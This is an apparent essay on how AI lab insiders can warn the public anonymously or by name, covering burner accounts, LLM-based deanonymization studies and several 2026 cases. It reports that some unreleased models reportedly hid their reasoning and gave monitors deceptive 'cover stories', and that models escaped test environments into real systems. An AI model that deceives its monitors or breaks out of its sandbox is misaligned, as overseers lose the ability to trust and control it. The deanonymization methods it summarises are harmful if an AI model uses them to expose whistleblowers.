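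Others cited an abandoned proposal to score conference attendees partly on how well they fitted the movement, and argued that reassurances are easy for people in power to give. One person trusted their local group but used a burner account because they feared journalists and did not want their posts to turn up in a search for their name. The commenters had little evidence beyond anecdotes, and the people with the strongest reasons to stay silent were presumably the least likely to add theirs.

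*Why People Use Burner Accounts*, a reply from February 2023, shows how differently readers can treat two claims from the same anonymous author. The author feared that their organisation would lose its significant funding from Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of effective altruist projects. They alleged that some groups kept blacklists of troublemakers, and that Open Philanthropy had bailed out Future Forum, a conference that had run into debt.

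The conference's lead organiser replied under his own name. He listed the dates of three grant approvals, the last on 18 July 2022, more than two weeks before the event began, and said the conference had never been in debt. The head of a firm that had helped run the event confirmed this. The anonymous author then retracted the claim.

Nobody refuted the claim about blacklists, mainly because it was too vague. The author said that supporting their wider complaints with more than 20 anecdotes would take a separate post and might reveal their identity. Any anonymous accuser faces this problem. The details that let readers check an accusation may also expose its author, so leaving them out is safer but gives readers little reason to believe the accusation.

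Burner accounts make it hard to count witnesses. Five accounts that report the same problem may belong to five people or to one, so a cautious reader would not treat them as five independent pieces of evidence. Critics of burner accounts said that the accused risk their reputations while the accuser risks nothing.

The best argument for anonymous accusations was that they can prompt others to come forward. Two people may each dismiss something odd they saw until a third describes the same thing, and someone with standing can then investigate. When a sceptic asked for a real case, a commenter recalled a man whom a community organisation had defended until anonymous accounts of his behaviour became public. The sceptic replied that people inside the community had known who wrote those accounts, and doubted that the accounts would have worked nearly as well otherwise.

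### Omega and the proposed panel

In 2023 a pseudonymous account called Omega published long critiques of two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture. Its main authors described themselves as a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical person who knew the effective altruism community. They did not claim to be frontier lab employees.

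To earn trust, Omega showed drafts to the organisations it criticised and to reviewers likely to disagree, answered comments at length, and logged its corrections. It also told readers not to assume that its authors were unbiased or had nothing to gain. But some of the evidence came from what they had seen themselves, and they often could not say so without revealing who they were.

Readers were harsher about the Conjecture critique, which judged the chief executive's character and claimed that the company had harmed the cause of AI safety among British policymakers. One commenter, who believed Omega was acting in good faith, said he could hardly judge the claim because the writers, their sources and the policymakers were all anonymous. He added that readers could not take into account any trust the writers had earned under their real names.

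In *Brief reflections on the Conjecture post and it's reception*, the non-technical author wrote that the reviewers had not anticipated many of the objections because they shared background knowledge that ordinary readers lacked. The author also suspected that commenters would have been gentler with a named person. Earlier, however, the author had found that anonymity improved the work, because they felt less need to protect their status and could concentrate on what was true. Readers cannot see this benefit, but it probably applies to some lab employees as well.

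One opponent demanded that Omega disclose its authors' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest, and proposed that a small panel of highly trusted people from different organisations review the credentials and possible biases of anonymous critics. The proposal scored minus 25, and the opponent had apparently created a burner account to post it. A commenter said that if people needed a burner account even to criticise Omega, Omega had probably been right to stay anonymous.

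The idea deserved a better reception, because a panel could vouch for a writer without the writer having to publish confidential details. Suppose it vouched for every real insider who applied and mistakenly vouched for one outsider in 50. Its endorsement would raise the reader's estimate that the writer is an insider from 30% to about 96%, higher than the convincing detail did.

A panel would still require the writer to reveal their name to several people in a small field, some of whom might know their managers. The panel could confirm where the writer worked and whether they had an obvious conflict of interest, but it could not easily confirm what had happened inside the company. Readers might also mistake the panel's approval of the writer for confirmation of the accusation. If a single trusted person vouched for the writer instead, fewer people would know the writer's name, but readers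 would depend on that one person's judgement.

### What an editor can check

News organisations already do something similar. On 24 November 2026 Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. They told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a deceptive "cover story". Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal or whether to train them at all. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

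A reporter and editor can check who their sources are, ask how each one knows what they claim, compare accounts from people who have not spoken to each other, and ask whether a source owns company shares or holds a grudge. They can also ask the companies to respond to the claims. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson denied in these replies that staff were worried.

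The editor may help readers most by confirming how many people are speaking. One person could run two dozen burner accounts, but a reporter who knows the names of two dozen sources can tell that they are separate people. A serious error would also damage Axios's reputation, whereas someone with a burner account can abandon it.

Axios described its sources in general terms, such as people "familiar with the internal debates", and some were outside the two companies. Readers therefore cannot tell how many sources had tested the models themselves, how many had heard about the results from colleagues, or how many supported each claim. Two dozen people may also be repeating a story that began with two or three. Alarmed employees are probably more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter, so the report is better evidence that serious concern exists than of how common it is.

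Public evidence supports part of the account. Anthropic had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so readers could tell without anonymous sources that the companies' internal models were ahead of their public ones. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead had written under his own name that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. One unnamed researcher predicted to Axios that models smarter than people would succeed in tricking them, and readers can assess the argument for that prediction without knowing who made it. But readers have to trust that Mills and her editors questioned the right people about the claim that internal models already give their monitors cover stories.

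## The risk of being identified and the choice to speak by name

The details that make an anonymous warning believable also make it easier to work out who wrote it (deanonymization). The writer's safety depends on the size of the anonymity set, the group of people who could have written the text given what it reveals about its author.

### Counting clues in bits

A yes-or-no answer that cuts a group in half gives one bit of information. Singling out one person among N takes log₂ N bits, the number of halvings needed to get from N to one. The staff numbers in the table below are illustrative.

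| What readers know about the writer | People who fit | Bits still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the English-speaking world | 490 million | 29 |
| Works at a particular lab | 4,000 | 12 |
| Belongs to its testing team | 60 | 6 |
| Attended the meeting where managers refused more time | 8 | 3 |

Naming the employer reveals about 17 bits, more than half of the total. An insider can hardly avoid this, because their job is why people take notice of the warning. They have more choice about whether to mention the testing team, the detail that made the earlier example convincing but could shrink the anonymity set from 4,000 people to 60 or fewer.

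Writing style can supply some of the information still needed to identify the author. Suppose a style match is 20 times more likely if a particular employee wrote the post than if someone else did, and that before the comparison everyone in the group was equally likely to be the author. Among 4,000 employees, a match leaves only a 0.5% chance that this person is the author. In the team of 60, the chance is 25%. Among the eight people at the meeting, it is 74%, so a manager who acted on the match would still accuse the wrong person about one time in four.

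### What AI tools have managed

Most pseudonymous writers used to be safe because nobody would spend hours piecing together clues to their identities. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this work cheaply in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, handles and anything else that led directly to the person. They then gave the summary to an agent that could search the web.

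The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for nearly all the rest, so about 90% of its guesses were right. The agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

These users had publicly linked their real identities to their accounts before the researchers removed the links, so they had probably made little effort to hide. The summaries also kept clues such as institutions and interests. Lermen and colleagues acknowledged that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify.

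They also tested the agent on interviews in which scientists described how they used AI in their research. Anthropic had partly redacted the transcripts before publishing them. The agent seems to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who talked about their past work. It made two apparent mistakes and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so these numbers are less certain. But the interviews are a closer parallel to an insider's warning, because the scientists had not published their identities alongside the text and the agent identified some of them from what they said about their work.

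Results varied greatly with how much people revealed. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the web-searching agent with a fixed series of steps, set so that 99% of its guesses were right. This method matched 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, but only 2.8% of Reddit users across film forums. Such a tool has little to work with if an employee posts once from a burner account, and much more if they keep a pseudonym for years, but readers rely on those same years of posts to judge the writer's record.

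An AI model can identify a writer from one short text if the writer has published a lot elsewhere. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who revealed OpenAI's exit agreement, described a 2026 test in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She gave Claude Opus 4.7, then a new model, 125 words from an unpublished column about a television series. It named her as the most likely author, while ChatGPT and Gemini named other writers. Claude also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. A friend repeated the tests on his own computer and got the same result.

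Piper was easy to identify because she has written publicly for her whole adult life. Claude failed to identify friends of hers who had published little under their own names, though some of its wrong guesses were close. Given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it named two other people in the channel, one of them Piper. A reader suspected that Claude tended to guess Piper because she was known for running such tests. That might explain this guess, but in further trials Claude named other mutual friends.

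Colleagues on a small team may pick up each other's habits in the same way. A tool that fails to identify a lab employee could still point to the right team, or to a colleague who didn't write the warning. Piper also found that Claude's explanations for its guesses were often nonsense, even when the guesses were right, so a persuasive explanation should not count as extra evidence.

Many lab researchers probably have less public writing than Piper but more than her friends. They have papers, blog posts or forum accounts under their own names, though co-authors and editors have shaped some of that writing. Piper expected models to need less public text over time to identify a writer. She predicted that within a year or two a company could paste a former employee's detailed anonymous review into a model and learn who wrote it.

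She suggested writing in a very different style or having an AI rewrite everything. Rewriting should help against a tool that recognises style, but it does little to hide identifying facts. The agent that identified 226 Hacker News users worked from summaries written by a language model, not from the users' original prose. Someone who rewrites a post but keeps the account of the meeting is still one of eight possible authors.

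Readers may also trust a rewritten text less, as they did with *The Possessed Machines*. If the writer uses a chatbot run by a frontier lab, that company receives the original draft. A model running on the writer's own computer avoids this problem.

### What an employer can add

An employer with access to its own records is probably better able than an outsider to identify an anonymous writer, though neither Piper nor Lermen and colleagues tested this. Companies usually hold years of their employees' messages and documents, which would provide writing samples even for someone who has never published anything. They may also know who attended a meeting, opened a file or complained about the same problem internally. This is an inference from the records companies usually keep, and does not show that any frontier lab has used them in this way.

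A company may also act without being sure who wrote the warning. It could question the eight people at the meeting, move a suspect off a sensitive project or stop inviting them to discussions. The writer can reduce the risk by leaving out who said what, or by waiting until more colleagues have heard about the problem. But a warning about a release planned for next week may then come too late.

A pseudonym is therefore still useful for keeping casual readers and search engines from linking an opinion to its author. It gives much less protection to someone who describes a meeting to an audience that includes their manager.

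### Whether to speak by name

An employee who expects colleagues to guess their identity may decide to sign the warning. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, Neel Nanda, Nate Soares and Richard Ngo disagreed about how much good signing would do and what its drawbacks would be.

Soares, who had co-written a book calling for a global halt to the development of superintelligence, wanted lab researchers who believed a halt would be better to say so plainly. He thought there was a huge difference between a lab saying that AI is risky and a lab asking governments to shut down every lab, including itself. Elected officials had noticed that the labs did not ask for a shutdown, and doubted that they were sincere about the risk. He thought even 12 respected people in one lab could gradually change what their colleagues felt able to say.

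Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who had signed the Right to Warn letter by name, doubted that a few more safety researchers would matter when someone as famous as Geoffrey Hinton was already warning the public. He said he would be shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of employees would call for a halt. To change a lab's culture, he preferred internal memos and open comments in company-wide channels, which would reach colleagues without creating a publicity problem.

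He also said that employees usually need permission to talk to journalists or appear on podcasts, and that the communications department may demand the right to edit a recording. He added that someone who embarrasses the company may not get permission again. Nanda thought a lab would be unwise to fire a researcher for their opinions, because it could create a martyr. He was more worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them.

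Soares accepted that a company could object to a researcher who repeatedly went on podcasts to attack the industry. He had in mind a friendly remark at the start or end of a technical interview, saying that the situation was crazy and everyone should stop. If a lab punished even that, he thought its safety researchers were helping to reassure the public about something they themselves found frightening, and that they should consider leaving and saying why. Nanda agreed that listeners might draw wrong conclusions from a careful interview, but thought the chance to influence decisions from inside was worth it.

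Ngo had once agreed with Nanda but now sided with Soares. He recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while he worked at OpenAI, and to a lesser extent at DeepMind. For a time he hardly cared whether he left OpenAI, yet he was still scared of doing anything that might get him fired. Looking back, he often could not identify anything concrete he should have feared. He suggested that employees look for actions a company could punish only by being obviously unjust, so that even being fired would help their cause.

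Nanda's main worry is hard to test, because a manager who quietly stops listening to someone leaves no public record. Ngo's fear may have been excessive, but fear can keep people silent whether or not the danger is real. Several events in autumn 2026 are better evidence of the visible harms and benefits.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on training AI models, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes. Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he said, but were racing because they didn't trust any rival to be as careful.

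Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed the warning while preparing legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) put the posts' total views at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but published a plan to keep building.

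This supports Soares's view that someone who leaves and says why can attract enormous attention. It is harder to tell how much of the attention came from Coxon's name. That summer, both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, so the public was already worried. Sanders had called for AI safeguards before. Amodei's plan suggests that even when a chief executive agrees, the company may not change what it does.

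Because Coxon gave his name, readers could weigh his motives. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Coxon said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned OpenAI equity, so a sceptic could say he might profit if a competitor suffered, although he had criticised OpenAI just as publicly.

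Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to do so later. His warning was therefore mostly a judgement about the future and a report of what his colleagues believed, and it is not evidence of a particular failure at Anthropic.

His case provides little evidence about retaliation. Anthropic could not fire him because he had already resigned, and he lost his unvested equity because of when he chose to leave. His case does show that leaving can be expensive, and that he was willing to accept the loss.

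### Serving staff who agreed with him

Two Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of Coxon's account and kept their jobs. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who led the company's alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct and that staff really believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

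Samuel Marks, who led Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, said he was speaking for himself and not for the company. He wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned, and that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only ways to "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Nolan noted that insiders had resigned with similar warnings before, but that this time important staff still at the company had confirmed them.

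After these two statements, readers no longer had to rely on one departing employee's description of his colleagues. The statements also show that at least some employees could say alarming things publicly without first resigning. Soares had made a similar point in 2025, noting that Hubinger seemed able to speak plainly and stay at Anthropic. But both men who made the statements held senior positions, and their chief executive soon said that he largely agreed with Coxon. A junior employee, or someone whose managers disagree with them, would have less reason to feel safe. The statements were also mostly opinions, and nobody outside the company can tell whether either man lost influence because of them.

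In the passages that Nolan quoted, Hubinger and Marks described the danger without asking for a halt. Supporting Coxon in this way was probably easier than making the statement Soares wanted. In July, more than 1,300 employees across the frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools that could deliberately slow the automation of AI development, which is also less than a halt. Nanda's guess that fewer than 50 employees would call for a full stop could therefore still be right, but many more were willing to publicly support restraint than his number might suggest. A company would also find it much harder to punish hundreds of signers than one.

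### OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

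OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not specify the violations or connect them to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

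The researchers disputed this in a joint letter on 8 October and in separate posts:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- **Wang** said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT department had failed to remove it when she asked.
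- **Balesni** believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

They also denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which had published an article about them on 1 September. They feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside evaluators less access, and said current employees had become afraid to speak.

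Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken real rules that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against other employees. To find out, an outsider would need to see the investigation's findings and know how the company had treated similar breaches by people outside the safety team. Wang's account confirms a dispute over access to an executive's email, but not whether she misused it. Korbak's account of a conversation is hard to check without a record of what the manager said.

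The firings are also poor evidence of how dangerous it is to sign a public warning, because the letter came afterwards. If Korbak's account is correct, they show that an employee can get into trouble even when communicating with an outside organisation the company itself invited. If OpenAI's is correct, they show only that working on safety does not exempt employees from rules about information. In either case, employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong may avoid even permitted conversations.

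*OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn*, a commentary on the 2024 letter, recounted a similar earlier dispute at OpenAI, the firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner. OpenAI's main official reason was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers. He said the company had told him it would have given him just a warning if he had not also written a memo about its security. The commentary reported seeing no denial.

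Two similar disputes do not prove that OpenAI uses information rules to remove its critics, since safety researchers often need to discuss their work with outsiders and may have more opportunities to break those rules. But the disputes show a problem with Ngo's suggestion. If a company fires someone who has handled confidential material, it can cite that material as the reason, and the public may never learn whether it was the real one. Firing an employee for a signed post that contains only opinions and public facts would be much harder to explain this way.
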